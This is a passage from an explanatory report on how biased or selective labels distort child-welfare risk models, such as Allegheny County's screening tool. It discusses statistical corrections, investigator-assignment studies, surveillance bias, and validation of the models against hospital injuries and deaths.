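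The model can learn the difference between Groups A and B only if its predictors reveal, at least roughly, who belongs to which. Otherwise, it would give both groups the average recorded rate of 5.6%. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) reports an experiment that distorted the labels in several datasets and removed, one at a time, the features most closely related to a protected characteristic such as race. Biased labels did the most damage in datasets whose features strongly revealed the characteristic. In two datasets whose features revealed little about it, even the most extreme label bias made no significant difference to the fairness measure. A hotline model with over a hundred predictors from jail, probation and birth records probably uses data closer to the first kind.

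The obvious fix is to train only on investigated children. In the example, this removes s from the calculation and gives both groups the same recorded rate, 12.5%, which is still higher than the true 10%. The Allegheny developers made this choice for Version 2. Of the 82,211 records, 45,801 were investigated, and Vaithianathan and colleagues used 32,224 of these for training and 13,577 for testing.

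This choice is reasonable, but it depends on the assumption about investigations. The county uses the tool on every incoming report, including the kinds that screeners used to turn away, but the training used none of the 36,410 records of screened-out children. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that a model trained this way estimates the chance of the outcome given that the county investigates, which may differ from the chance for all reports with the same facts. Once a tool is in use, its scores also affect which families the county investigates, and therefore which records are available to train the next version.

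Training on investigated cases also does not correct for differences in t and f between groups. Suppose that caseworkers are more willing to record harm on thin evidence in Group A, so that f there is 10% instead of 5%. Of the 540 unharmed children investigated in Group A, 54 now get a positive label, in addition to the same 48 harmed children. Group A's rate of recorded harm among investigated children becomes 102 out of 600, or 17%, compared with 12.5% in Group B. More than half of Group A's positive labels now belong to children who suffered no harm, but the developer would see only that Group A has more recorded harm.

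### Why a high AUC reveals none of this

The AUC compares a model's scores with the recorded labels, so it cannot detect errors in the labels. Testing on held-out records does not help, because their labels contain the same errors.

For the same two groups, with f at 5% in both, a model that predicted every recorded label perfectly would have an AUC of 100% on those labels. Its AUC for actual harm would be only about 67%, because it would miss 128 of the 200 harmed children and flag about 40 unharmed ones. A model that identified harmed children perfectly would have an AUC of about 79% on the recorded labels. A developer who compared the two models on the recorded labels would therefore choose the one that misses most of the harmed children. A model that used only group membership would reach 59% on the recorded labels but would be no better than chance at predicting harm.

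Selective labels also limit what the 76% reported for Version 2 can show. It comes from the 13,577 investigated test records, so it does not measure how well the tool ranks the kinds of reports that the county used to screen out. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider the AUC inappropriate for this reason in their own Allegheny study. They measure precision instead, the share of the highest-scored investigated cases that turn out positive, although this also relies on the recorded outcomes.

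An overall error rate for the labels would not reveal the problem either. In the two-group example, 79 of Group A's 1,000 labels and about 90 of Group B's are wrong, so the labels are about 92% accurate for Group A and 91% for Group B, but they record twice as much harm in one group as in the other. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), a paper on statistical studies that use AI-generated labels, makes the general point that error rates show how many labels are wrong but not which ones.

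Fairness tests can fail in the same way. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) proves that a model can meet a fairness requirement on the recorded labels but violate it on the true labels if label error rates differ between groups. In the case where f is 10% in Group A, a model that predicted 17% for Group A and 12.5% for Group B would match the investigated records exactly, so an auditor who compared predictions with records would find it equally accurate for both groups.

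*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) warns that evaluations can mislead when they ignore the gap between proxy and target. It also warns that collecting better data carries social risks in areas such as child welfare. Researchers have therefore tried to correct for the errors using data that agencies already have.

### Estimating what happens without an investigation

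Counterfactual risk models account for the effects of intervention. Coston and colleagues had data on more than 30,000 calls to Allegheny County, and they trained one of these models only on the calls the county had screened out, because only those files show what happened without an investigation. They could not use placement as the label because the county observes it only after investigating, so they predicted whether a call would lead to a re-referral within six months. For comparison, they trained an ordinary model on all the calls.

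The method needs three assumptions. One family's investigation must not affect another family's outcome. The recorded facts must include everything that influenced both the screening decision and the outcome. Every kind of call must have some chance of being screened out (positivity), because otherwise the model has no examples to learn from.

Testing the model is difficult because nobody knows what would have happened to the investigated families if the county had left them alone. Coston and colleagues use what statisticians call a doubly robust estimate. It starts with the predicted risk r(x) for every call and then uses the screened-out calls to correct the predictions. An investigated call contributes r(x). A screened-out call, with Y equal to 1 if a re-referral followed and 0 if not, contributes:

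r(x) + [Y − r(x)] / [1 − s(x)]

For example, the model might predict a 20% risk for a type of call that the county screens out a quarter of the time. A screened-out call of this type that leads to a re-referral contributes 0.2 + 0.8/0.25 = 3.4. The number is large because the call also represents three similar calls that the county investigated. The average contribution over all calls is the estimated re-referral rate without investigations. With enough data, this estimate is right if either the predicted risks or the estimated investigation rates are right, which is why the method is called doubly robust.

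In a simulation where Coston and colleagues knew the models' true performance, the doubly robust evaluation estimated it most accurately, while the standard evaluation rated the wrong model higher. On the Allegheny calls, the standard evaluation again rated the ordinary model higher, while the doubly robust evaluation rated the counterfactual model higher. The researchers then looked at the children whom courts had later placed. If each model had selected half of all calls for investigation, about the county's rate at the time, the ordinary model would have selected just over half of these cases and the counterfactual model 73%. As predictors of placement, the ordinary model had an AUC of 48%, slightly worse than guessing, and the counterfactual model had 62%. The ordinary model probably did worse because it had learned that investigated families had fewer re-referrals, without accounting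 for the fact that the investigations had helped.

This is good evidence that intervention effects matter in practice, though the comparison with placements assumes that social workers judge risk competently. The method still depends on the data including everything that influenced the screeners, which nobody can test. Coston and colleagues argue that their data capture most of it, including the type of allegation and the workers' own ratings of risk and danger, but a rating doesn't record everything the caller said. For CPS reports, which the county must investigate, there are no screened-out calls to learn from. The method also requires an outcome that the county can observe without investigating, so it removes one bias but leaves the developer with a label that has more measurement error. In Allegheny that label was re-referral, which the county dropped in Version 2.

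### Learning from screeners who agree

If screeners always turn away a certain kind of call, the positivity condition fails and reweighting the data cannot supply the missing outcomes. De-Arteaga and colleagues treat the screeners' agreement as information, because experienced people who consistently make the same decision about a type of case may know something that placement does not capture.

Usually only one screener decides each call, so agreement between screeners can't be observed directly. De-Arteaga and colleagues first train a model to predict the screeners' decisions, then select the calls where it gives one decision a probability of at least 95%. A prediction could reach that threshold because a single screener with fixed habits works every night shift, so they calculate how much each prediction would change if one screener's past decisions had slightly more weight. They remove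 from the selection any call where one or a few screeners largely determine the prediction. They label the remaining selected calls with the screeners' usual decision instead of placement. All other calls keep the placement label.

They tested the method on 46,544 Allegheny referrals from before the county had a tool. A model trained only on placement failed to give priority to many cases in which investigators had substantiated the allegation or offered services. The model with combined labels did considerably better on those cases while remaining about as good at predicting placement. This suggests that screeners were picking up kinds of risk that seldom end in a removal. But substantiation and services are also agency decisions, so the result shows better agreement with the agency as a whole, and it is only indirect evidence about harm. (Comparing one model's scores with several outcomes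 is more convincing when some of them come from outside the agency.)

The method assumes that consistent decisions are correct, which De-Arteaga and colleagues say nobody can test from the decisions alone. They tested what happens when the assumption is false, using emergency-room records and 20 simulated experts who choose patients for priority care. The researchers set the patients' true needs, so they could measure the AUC against the truth. When every expert wrongly denied priority to 80% of the women who needed it, the decisions about these women were mixed, and the method filtered out the prejudice. The combined labels gave an AUC of 81%, compared with 80% for a model trained only on hospital admissions. When every expert denied priority to all women, the AUC fell to 60% because the method treated the unanimous decisions as correct.

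As a warning sign, they suggest checking whether the new labels change how many people from each group the model flags. In Allegheny, the share of top-scored calls that involved at least one Black child rose only from 48.8% to 50.0%. This small change makes a large new racial bias less likely, but the check would not reveal a bias already present in both kinds of label, or a shared mistake unrelated to race. If a county's screeners had always turned away reports about hungry teenagers because they assumed teenagers could feed themselves, a model trained with this method would learn to rate hungry teenagers as safe.

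### Adjusting for error rates

If the error rates are known, a developer can run the formula backwards. Write p for the recorded rate among investigated children. If investigation is unrelated to harm given x, the harm rate is:

h = (p − f) / (t − f)

In Group B, p is 12.5%, so h is 7.5/75, or 10%. In Group A, where f is higher, p is 17% and h is 7/70, also 10%. Both answers are correct. But a developer who wrongly assumed that f was also 5% in Group A would get 12/75, or 16%, and would conclude that Group A was much more dangerous than Group B.

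Guerdan and colleagues build this adjustment into training. A model learns by reducing its loss, a measure of how far its predictions are from the labels. They change the loss so that, on average, the faulty labels give the same loss as the true ones would have. With t at 80% and f at 5%, a recorded yes counts as about 1.27 of a yes minus 0.27 of a no, and a recorded no counts as about 1.07 of a no minus 0.07 of a yes. For a harmed child, who gets a recorded yes 80% of the time, these weights average to one yes. The method also reweights the cases to make up for past decisions about whom to treat or investigate, so it deals with measurement error, intervention effects and selection bias together.

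To estimate the error rates, Guerdan and colleagues propose using "anchors", cases or populations whose true risk is known. If some children are certainly at no risk, the recorded rate among them is f, and if others are certain to suffer harm, the recorded rate among them is t. The true harm rate in the whole population can take the place of either anchor. These requirements are reasonable in medicine, where a biopsy can settle a diagnosis. In child protection, nobody knows the overall harm rate, and it is hard to think of a group of reported children who are certainly safe.

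Estimated error rates are also much less useful than known ones. In simulations with 60,000 cases, the full correction reached 73% to 75% accuracy when Guerdan and colleagues supplied the true error rates, close to the 77% of a model trained on the true outcomes. Accuracy fell to between 65% and 69% when the method estimated the rates. In one setting, where false positives and false negatives were equally common, a model that accounted for the decision but ignored label errors reached 75%, more than the full correction with estimated rates. A developer with poor estimates could therefore make a model worse by correcting for label errors.

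The method also assumes that error rates do not depend on x once the decision is fixed. Guerdan and colleagues let them differ between people who did and did not receive the intervention, and found good reason to do so in data on a health programme. When high cost was used as a sign of medical need, the false positive rate was 37% among patients outside the programme and 64% among those enrolled, probably because the programme's closer supervision cost money. An investigation could have a similar effect on a family's records. But the basic method still does not handle errors that differ between neighbourhoods or kinds of family, and those are the errors that can reverse a ranking. If the errors are uniform, the correction changes the predicted probabilities but, in principle, not the order of the cases, so a tool that reports only ranks from 1 to 20 would give almost the same scores as before.

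### Asking how much hidden harm would change the answer

In a sensitivity analysis, the auditor supposes that some number of cases have the wrong label and calculates how far the conclusions could change, without trying to recover the true labels. In the earlier example of five children, a court removed the two who scored 18 and 9, and the AUC was 83%. Now suppose that one of the three left at home also suffered harm, but the records don't show which one. The true AUC is 100% if it was the child who scored 12, and 50%, no better than guessing, if it was the child who scored 3.

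*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) applies this reasoning to COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Its label is a new arrest, so it misses people who reoffend without being arrested. Measured against arrests, the AUC was about 69% for both Black and white defendants. If 5% of the white defendants had reoffended without an arrest, the true AUC for that group could be anywhere from 63% to 76%. If 12% had, the range would be 51% to 84%.

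They also calculated that 20 hidden reoffenders would be enough to overturn the finding that COMPAS scores mean the same thing for Black and white defendants, if all 20 were white defendants with a score of 8 out of 10. Spreading them more evenly across the scores raised the number only to 30. In a second dataset, from Pennsylvania's sentencing commission, a tool seemed to overestimate the risk of white offenders, but it would look accurate if 6.9% of the white offenders who reoffended had escaped arrest.

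This approach requires less information than the other corrections because it can be used without knowing which labels are wrong, but the ranges it produces are often too wide to support a conclusion. In their main analysis, Fogliato and colleagues assume that nobody is arrested for a crime they did not commit and that the records for Black defendants contain no errors. They call these assumptions implausible and make them to keep the presentation simple, and they show how to remove the second. An auditor of child-welfare labels would need to allow for errors in both directions, because courts sometimes remove children who have suffered no harm.

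An auditor can do this by trying a range of values in the formula. In the invented county, a recorded rate of 17% in Group A implies a harm rate of 16% if f is 5% and 10% if f is 10%. Group B's harm rate is 10%. Group A may therefore be considerably more dangerous than Group B, or its caseworkers may simply be quicker to record harm, and the auditor cannot tell which from the training records.

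## Separating agency behaviour from family risk

An auditor can separate real danger from caseworkers' habits by comparing the labels of similar families who happened to get different caseworkers. If the label changes with the caseworker, it records the agency's behaviour as well as the family's.

### Comparing workers who get similar cases

Some offices give each new case to whichever investigator is next in line, so chance decides which families each investigator gets. Suppose two investigators each get 400 cases this way, and one removes children in 8 cases (2%) and the other in 24 (6%). The two sets of families should be about equally dangerous, and a gap this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, so the two investigators probably apply different standards. When auditing a whole office, it is better to test all the investigators at once than to look for the most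 extreme pair. An office with 50 investigators has 1,225 possible pairs, and several would differ this much even if everyone applied the same standard.

The test works only if investigators take turns. Supervisors may instead give the hardest cases to experienced staff, who would then have good reason to remove more children. The auditor should drop any kind of case that bypasses the rotation, then check that facts recorded before the assignment, such as the child's age and the allegation, do not predict which investigator gets the case.

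Even a well-run test cannot detect habits that the whole office shares. If all 50 investigators remove children on weak evidence, their removal rates will match.

### The Michigan study

*Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems* (Baron, Doyle and colleagues, 2023) uses this kind of assignment to measure racial gaps in foster care placement. Michigan's hotline sends each call to the available screener who has waited longest since their last one. Accepted calls go to a local office, where investigators take most cases in rotation. However, experienced investigators tend to get sexual abuse cases, and repeat reports often go back to the earlier investigator, so the study excludes both kinds. That left 206,570 calls answered by 162 screeners from 2017 to 2019, and 244,576 investigations by 814 investigators from 2008 to 2019.

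The study compared calls from the same day and shift, and investigations from the same ZIP code and year. The child's age, the allegation and the type of caller strongly predicted whether a screener would accept a call. They did not predict whether the call went to a strict or lenient screener, as expected if the queue assigns calls without regard to these factors.

Baron and colleagues compare Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment, defined by whether the agency would investigate them again within six months if they stayed at home. They call any remaining racial gap in decisions an "unwarranted disparity". It includes gaps that arise through poverty or anything else that differs by race, so it doesn't measure prejudice alone.

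Nobody can observe what would have happened at home to a child who went into foster care. The queue helps with this problem too, because it gives each screener something close to a random sample of calls. If a screener's calls almost never lead to a placement, nearly all of the children stay at home, where the files record what happens next, and the result holds for calls in general. If no screener has a placement rate of exactly zero, the researchers can draw a line through those who come close. For example, if 13.2%, 13.5% and 13.8% of the children left at home are investigated again for screeners with placement rates of 3%, 2% and 1%, the line reaches 14.1% at a placement rate of zero. The actual Michigan estimates were 14.1% for white children and 12.9% for Black children.

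Of every 1,000 white children in the calls, about 141 would face another investigation if they stayed at home. The published rates imply that about 57 of them were in calls that screeners turned away. The other 84, or about 60%, were in calls that screeners accepted. For Black children, the same calculation gives 82 out of 129, or nearly 64%. Baron and colleagues repeat it for children who would not face another investigation if they stayed at home, and for investigators' decisions.

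| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| **Would be investigated again if left at home** | 12.9% | 14.1% |
| **Screened in, at equal potential** | 63.2% | 58.2% |
| **Placed after an investigation, at equal potential** | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| **Placed, among all calls, at equal potential** | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| **Placed, among children with potential for future maltreatment** | 7.9% | 3.9% |
| **Placed, among children without it** | 1.9% | 1.4% |

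Overall, calls about Black children were 1.1 percentage points more likely to end in foster care (the rounded rates in the table give 1.2). Only 2% of all calls ended that way, so Baron and colleagues describe the gap as a 55% higher likelihood.

A child enters foster care only if a screener accepts the call and an investigator then removes the child, so the placement gap can be divided between screeners and investigators. Suppose screeners had accepted calls about white children at the Black rate, which is five points higher, and investigators had removed 3.1% of the extra children. The white placement rate would have risen by about 0.16 points, or 13% of the gap. If investigators had removed the extra children at the Black rate of 4.8%, the rise would have been 0.24 points, or about 20% of the gap. The paper's full calculation treats children with and without potential for future maltreatment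 separately and gives 12.5% and 18.6%. Screeners therefore account for up to 19% of the gap and investigators for the rest.

The top of the table matters as much as the 55% for choosing a label. White children were slightly more likely than Black children to face another investigation, but less likely to enter foster care. If the predictors reveal race, a model trained on placement could rank Black children as the higher-risk group, while a model trained on re-investigation could rank white children higher. This is the same reversal as in the invented county, but in real records. If re-investigation stood for the target harm, the placement label would catch 7.9% of the Black children who suffer it and 3.9% of the white children.

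Most of the gap is among children with potential for future maltreatment, where it is estimated at 4 points (standard error 1.3). The half-point gap among the other children is not statistically significant. Baron and colleagues therefore suggest that investigators may be leaving white children in dangerous homes, and they cite earlier Michigan research in which foster care improved outcomes for children in borderline cases. A developer who assumed that the label was wrong only because Black children were removed needlessly might correct it in the wrong direction.

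The label may also depend on which investigator's turn it was to take the case. In the cases with potential for future maltreatment, white investigators were 8.4 percentage points more likely to place Black children than white children, while Black investigators were 5.7 points less likely. Since 86% of the investigators were white, the average mostly reflects their decisions. This result is less certain than the main one because, after the researchers accounted for other investigator traits, such as working in an urban county, the difference between white and Black investigators fell from 14 points to about 8 and was no longer statistically significant.

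The method assumes that workers affect future maltreatment only by placing children. An investigator who gets a mother into treatment breaks this assumption. Baron and colleagues reply that investigators recommended services without a removal in only 6.8% of cases, and that few families take up such offers. Their direct test gave estimates between −0.6 and +1.4 points for an investigation's effect on later maltreatment, but the standard error was 3 points, so a sizeable effect is still possible. However, contact with investigators would erase the racial gap only if it lowered the risk for Black children by about five points and raised it for white children by as much, which seems unlikely.

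Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024) extend the comparison to most states in *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement*. National data do not identify the workers, so the researchers calculate the gap under two extreme assumptions. One is that every placed child would have faced another investigation if left at home. The other is that placed children would have faced one only as often as the children who stayed home. The two estimates are close because agencies place only 6.2% of the children they investigate. The gap appears nationally and shrank between 2008 and 2020, so a model trained on older placements would learn a larger gap. The national analysis lacks random assignment, however, so part of the gap could arise because Black families live in places where agencies remove more children of every race.

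### Re-investigation is an agency record too

Both studies use one agency record to evaluate another. A child who suffers for six months counts as safe unless somebody makes a new report and a screener accepts it. Baron and colleagues acknowledge that re-investigation is an imperfect proxy and defend it in several ways.

One defence is that the original investigator controls neither the new report nor the decision to accept it. Another is that over-reporting of Black families would make the measured gap too small. Suppose that 100 Black children would face another investigation, but 20 of them only because their neighbours are quick to call. Investigators recognize that those 20 are safe and place 8 of the other 80. The placement rate is 10% among the children in danger, but 8% among all 100. The researchers cite evidence that medical staff report Black children more readily in equally severe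 cases.

They also replaced re-investigation with later substantiation or later placement as the outcome. The investigators' part of the gap was 1.4 points with either measure, compared with 1.7 points in the main analysis. With shorter periods, it was 1.5 or 1.6 points. The gap was 1.8 points both for reports from professionals legally required to report suspicions and for reports from everyone else.

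These checks make it unlikely that the result depends on one quirk of the data, but every alternative outcome is still an agency record. Severity is the harder problem because one new investigation may concern a filthy kitchen and another a broken arm. If the Black children in the comparison faced more serious danger, some of the gap would be justified. Substantiation and placement capture severity only as the agency judges it. An outcome the agency doesn't decide, such as injuries treated in hospital, would be a better check. The evidence that workers differ is therefore stronger than the evidence on the exact size of the racial gap.

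### How much does being watched add?

Re-investigation and re-referral are also misleading if some families have more people watching them. A nurse who visits every week may notice and report a problem that would go unseen in a family without those visits. Researchers call this surveillance bias, and they disagree about its size.

*Surveillance Bias in Child Maltreatment* (Drake, Jonson-Reid and Kim, 2017) traces one influential estimate, a 50% increase in reports, to a review that relied on two small trials. In one trial, 5 of 67 visited families were reported, compared with 1 of 44 others. Home visitors had made three of the five reports. The reviewers therefore treated the other two as the true number and calculated a 150% increase, but these counts are too small to support a general adjustment.

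*Impact of Intervention Surveillance Bias on Analysis of Child Welfare Report Outcomes* (Chaffin and Bard, 2006) tested the idea on far more families. According to Drake and colleagues' summary, the first study followed 2,618 participants in family programmes for three years. About 27% were reported, or 26% excluding those reported only by programme staff, so surveillance added roughly 6% to the number of reported families. The second study compared 9,514 participants in a nurse home-visiting programme with a similar number of matched families, and surveillance again accounted for at most 6% of reports. The bias was greater while families were receiving services.

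Drake and colleagues then used records of 825,763 children in 44 states to examine who makes re-reports. They assume that re-reports caused by surveillance come from mental-health and social-service staff. If surveillance turned every 100 re-reports into 150, these staff would therefore have to make at least a third of them. A report from these staff also adds a new child to the figures only if nobody else reports that child. After three years, only 8% of the re-reported children had re-reports from these staff alone. In the 35 states with usable data on services, the researchers estimate that surveillance raised re-reports among served families by 4.5% after three months and 1.8% after three years.

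Holland, Esserman and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Surveillance Bias in Child Maltreatment Reporting During Home Visiting Program Involvement*, reach a much higher figure. They matched 4,015 home-visited families in Connecticut with 15,870 similar families and compared how investigated reports changed after the visits ended. They attribute 25.6% of the visited families' investigated reports to surveillance. That is an increase of about 34% in the units Drake and colleagues use, since there are 25.6 extra reports for every 74.4 others.

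Part of the difference may come from the families studied. Drake and colleagues studied children already known to agencies and did not test first reports. The Connecticut children left the programme at just over a year old on average, too young to have a teacher who might notice a bruise. But Chaffin and Bard also studied families with new babies and found little bias, so age can't be the whole explanation. Holland and colleagues' method can capture extra reports from doctors and others whom the programme brings into contact with the family. This may explain why home visitors made only 10% of the reports in a sample of 194 families. The method could also overstate the bias if some families left the programme because someone had reported them.

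The national evidence suggests that this kind of surveillance adds little to a re-referral label that covers two or three years. Developers have more reason to worry about labels that cover short periods, when the effect is largest, or that record first reports about babies. None of these studies measures the effect of living in a heavily policed neighbourhood, where families may attract more attention whether or not they receive services.

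In 2011, Drake and several other researchers looked for racial bias in reporting by comparing racial gaps in maltreatment reports with gaps in infant mortality and other health outcomes. Child-protection staff do not decide which infants die, so if the gap in deaths is as wide as the gap in reports, real differences in children's circumstances could explain both without any bias among callers. This is a useful check on the claim that reporting gaps must come from prejudice, but similar gaps do not prove that reports are accurate. Many infant deaths have medical causes unrelated to maltreatment, and a smaller real difference combined with biased reporting could produce the same gap in reports. The comparison also leaves out what happens after the call. Even if reports follow real hardship fairly well, investigators could still treat equally endangered children differently, as they seem to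 do in Michigan.

### Agency behaviour in the predictors

A model can learn the agency's habits from its inputs as well as its label. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* examines the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, a questionnaire on which caseworkers rate a family's risk factors and the overall risk to the child. The researchers analysed records of 2,000 Washington State cases to find which ratings best predicted the overall risk rating. The main caregiver's cooperation with the agency had the highest odds ratio. Each step towards a worse rating multiplied the odds of an overall finding of risk by 1.52, compared with 1.41 for the caregiver's stress.

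Uncooperative parents may really be more dangerous, for example because they are hiding something or refusing treatment. This analysis can't show whether they are, because the same caseworker rated both the cooperation and the overall risk, and the researchers did not compare either rating with later harm. Cooperation may also depend on how the investigator behaves, since a parent who refuses to let in a brusque investigator might have let in a patient one. If a worker's annoyance affects both a predictor and the label, as the Ontario findings on substantiation suggest it might, the model will seem accurate because it is predicting one of the worker's opinions from another.

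The ratings also differed from the caseworkers' own notes. Where the notes described an unsafe home, the questionnaire recorded no such risk in 31.5% of cases. For economic hardship, the figure was 27.2%. The researchers warn that these are not error rates, since a worker may record past abuse on the questionnaire and then write in the notes that the child is now safe. Still, a developer who uses only the questionnaire will miss some of what the worker knew.

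Auditors can apply the rotation test to inputs like these. If investigators with similar caseloads give very different cooperation ratings, the rating depends partly on the investigator.

Some predictors come from other institutions' records. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 audit of the Allegheny tool, covers the version in use in July 2021 and its training data from 2010 to 2014. Several predictors record whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail, on juvenile probation, or eligible for certain public benefits. A father who spent one night in jail at 19 is still flagged at 40, even if prosecutors dropped the charges, and nothing he does as a parent can remove the flag.

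The jail flag appeared on 65% of referrals involving a household with at least one Black member and 40% of other referrals. For juvenile probation, the figures were 27% and 9%. Behavioural-health records come from public agencies, so they probably don't include therapy that a parent pays for privately. The auditors found people whose records were identical except for the alleged perpetrator's behavioural-health history, and those with the history scored up to three points higher on the 20-point scale.

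These predictors barely improved the forecasts, so the county's stated aim of using as much information as possible is a weak reason to keep them. The AUC was 73.9% with all the predictors and 73.7% after the auditors retrained the model without the juvenile probation records. Removing the "ever in" flags also gave 73.7%. But the AUC averages over all families and can hide large changes for a few of them. Without the probation records, the share of probation-affected families rated high-risk fell by more than 10%.

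The audit measured accuracy against placement, and other predictors may carry the same information as the removed records, so an unchanged AUC doesn't show that those records were unrelated to harm. Removing the "ever in" flags did little to narrow the racial gap. Among referrals listing five or more people, the model recommended investigating 47.4% of the Black households and 30% of the others, a gap of 17.4 points. Without the flags, the gap was 15.6 points. The retrained model had fewer inputs from the jail and the benefits office, but it was still trained to predict which children the courts had removed.

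## Checking scores against injuries and deaths

In outcome cross-validation, the developer trains a model on a proxy label, such as placement, and then compares its scores with an outcome that the agency does not decide, such as a hospital visit for a broken arm. If placement reflected only the agency's habits, children with high scores would suffer hardly more injuries than children with low scores.

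Deaths and serious injuries are usually too rare to train a model on, but they can still be used to test one. *Predictive Risk Model FAQ*, a guide on the website of North Carolina's legislature, advises states to run this check. In *Los Angeles County Risk Stratification Model*, Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues (2022) explain that the check matters because a model that predicted removals but not harm could direct supervisors to the wrong investigations.

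To run the test, an auditor matches the agency's files with hospital or death records, takes each child's score at the date of a report, and checks whether children with higher scores have more injuries or deaths afterwards. The auditor then repeats the comparison with a placebo outcome, one that maltreatment should not affect. Families with high scores might use the hospital more or have records that are easier to match. If so, they would also show more of the placebo outcome, and the auditor would have reason not to trust the link with injuries.

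### Injuries in Allegheny County

The Allegheny developers matched the county's reports with records from UPMC Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, which most of the county's children use. Their 2020 results cover 47,305 children reported between April 2010 and May 2016. The tool went live in August 2016, so nobody who screened these reports had seen a score.

Among children with scores in the top 5%, 14.5 per 100 visited the hospital with an injury of any cause during the follow-up period, compared with 4.9 per 100 in the bottom half. The rates were 2.0 and 0.2 per 100 for injuries that the hospital recorded as abuse, and 1.0 and 0.1 per 100 for suicide attempts and self-harm. Cancer, the placebo outcome, showed no association with the score.

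Despite these large ratios, 98 of every 100 children in the top 5% had no recorded abuse injury. The bottom half contains about ten times as many children as the top 5%, so even with a rate one-tenth as high, it had the same number of cases, roughly 47. A county that investigated only the top 5% would have missed at least as many children with abuse injuries as it reached.

Comparing the top 5% with the bottom half leaves out everyone in between, which makes the contrast sharper. For Version 2, Vaithianathan and colleagues instead compared children who met the county's high-risk definition with all other reported children. They give the results as odds ratios, where 1 means no link.

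| Hospital visit after the report | All children | Black children | Non-Black children |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any injury** | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| **Abuse injury** | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| **Suicide attempt or self-harm** | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| **Cancer (placebo)** | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

These links are much weaker than in the 2020 figures. The ratio is also lower for abuse injuries than for injuries in general, but it should be higher if the score picks out abuse in particular.

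The link between high scores and injuries is weaker for Black children than for others. This could be because agencies remove Black children over milder concerns, so that a high score corresponds to less danger. The odds ratios can't show whether this is the reason, because they compare children only with others in the same racial group. If 10% of low-scored Black children and 5% of low-scored non-Black children in a hypothetical county visited the hospital with an injury, the published ratios would imply rates of about 13.5% and 9% among high-scored children, so the rate would still be higher for Black children. An auditor would need each group's injury rate at a score of 18 to tell whether that score corresponds to the same danger in both groups.

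### Problems with the cancer placebo

Vaithianathan and colleagues take the lack of a strong correlation with cancer as a sign that the tool is "accurately identifying children at risk of abuse-related injuries only", but the table does not support so strong a conclusion. For non-Black children, the ratio for cancer is statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 2.43) and slightly higher than the ratio for abuse injuries. For all children, the confidence interval for cancer runs from 0.95 to 1.61, which is consistent with either no effect or a sizeable one.

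Chance is one explanation. Childhood cancer is rare, and the 82,211 records in the analysis cover only 46,507 children, so one child with cancer and six reports could count six times. Unless the calculation allowed for this, the confidence intervals are too narrow. A real link is also possible, since a seriously ill child sees many doctors and nurses, any of whom might call the hotline. Finally, high-scored families may have records that are easier to match. This is the most worrying explanation because it would inflate the injury ratios as well. An auditor could look into it by adding other placebos, such as appendicitis, which a parent can do little to cause or prevent.

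Mathematica's *Using Hospital Data to Predict Child Maltreatment Risk*, a study in San Diego, used a much broader placebo, hospital visits unrelated to maltreatment. It reports that risk levels were strongly associated with maltreatment-related injuries but not with these visits. If high-scored families simply used hospitals more, they should have had more unrelated visits too. The test's weakness is that it relies on hospital staff to decide which injuries are related to maltreatment.

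### Deaths and near-deaths

Recording a death takes less judgement than coding an injury. Vaithianathan, Rouland and Putnam-Hornstein (2018), in *Injury and Mortality Among Children Identified as at High Risk of Maltreatment*, trained a model to predict substantiated maltreatment among children born in New Zealand in 2010, then scored every child born in 2011. Children in the top 10% of scores were 4.8 times as likely as the rest to die between the ages of one month and one year, and twice as likely to be hospitalised. For the top 20%, the figures were 4.2 and 1.8. NEJM Journal Watch describes the study as a test of whether known risk factors for substantiation merely reflect surveillance or reporting bias. Such bias could not easily produce a difference in deaths, but infants also die of infections and other illnesses that are more common in poor families.

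The Los Angeles model predicts placement within two years and flags the riskiest 10% of investigations for extra supervision. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues tested it on past cases and found that maltreatment deaths, near-deaths and homicides were two to five times as common among the children it would have flagged. It would have flagged 10 of 19 homicide victims (52.6%) before they died, compared with 9.9% of children who did not die. With so few victims, the true share could plausibly be from 29% to 76%, but even 29% is nearly three times the rate for other children.

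The homicide data are more independent of the agency than the near-death data. The homicides come from death certificates, while the near-deaths come from the county's own notices to the state that abuse or neglect nearly killed a child. If the county overlooks a case of abuse, that case will also be missing from the test.

In Allegheny County, the developers of Version 2 compared four kinds of statistical model. Ordinary logistic regression had an AUC of 64% for placement, while the other three, including the LASSO model the county chose, reached about 76%. The developers then measured how much the risk of a death or near-death more than 50 days after a report rose with each extra point on the 20-point scale. It rose by 0.061 per 1,000 children for logistic regression and by between 0.059 and 0.074 for the others. Raising the AUC for placement by about 12 points therefore brought no detectable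 improvement in predicting deaths and near-deaths, although there were so few that a real improvement could easily have gone unnoticed.

A second Allegheny model, for newborns, shows this difference more clearly. It chooses families for Hello Baby, a voluntary support programme, and its label is removal before the child's third birthday. Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, tested it on 52,520 births. Children in the top 5% of scores were 5.54 times as likely as the rest to die or nearly die from violence, an accident or maltreatment. (The abstract calls these events "maltreatment-related", but they include deaths such as accidental drownings.)

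The published rates imply that about 93 children died or nearly died in these ways, about 21 of whom were in the top 5%. The top 5% therefore accounted for 54% of removals but only about 23% of the deaths and near-deaths. (The paper swaps the terms "recall" and "precision" in its removal figures.) The model is clearly better than chance at identifying children in mortal danger, but it is much better at identifying children whom a court will remove.

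### Neglect, poverty and the order of events

A test based on injuries misses many neglected children. The hungry boy in Pittsburgh may never need a hospital, and if he doesn't, the test would count a high score for him as a false alarm. *Prevalence of Injuries Among Medicaid Enrolled Infants Prior to Child Abuse* found that 70% of infants diagnosed with maltreatment had no documented injury before the diagnosis. (Medicaid is public health insurance for people on low incomes.) Most Allegheny reports do not allege outright abuse, so the test covers only a small part of what the county wants to prevent.

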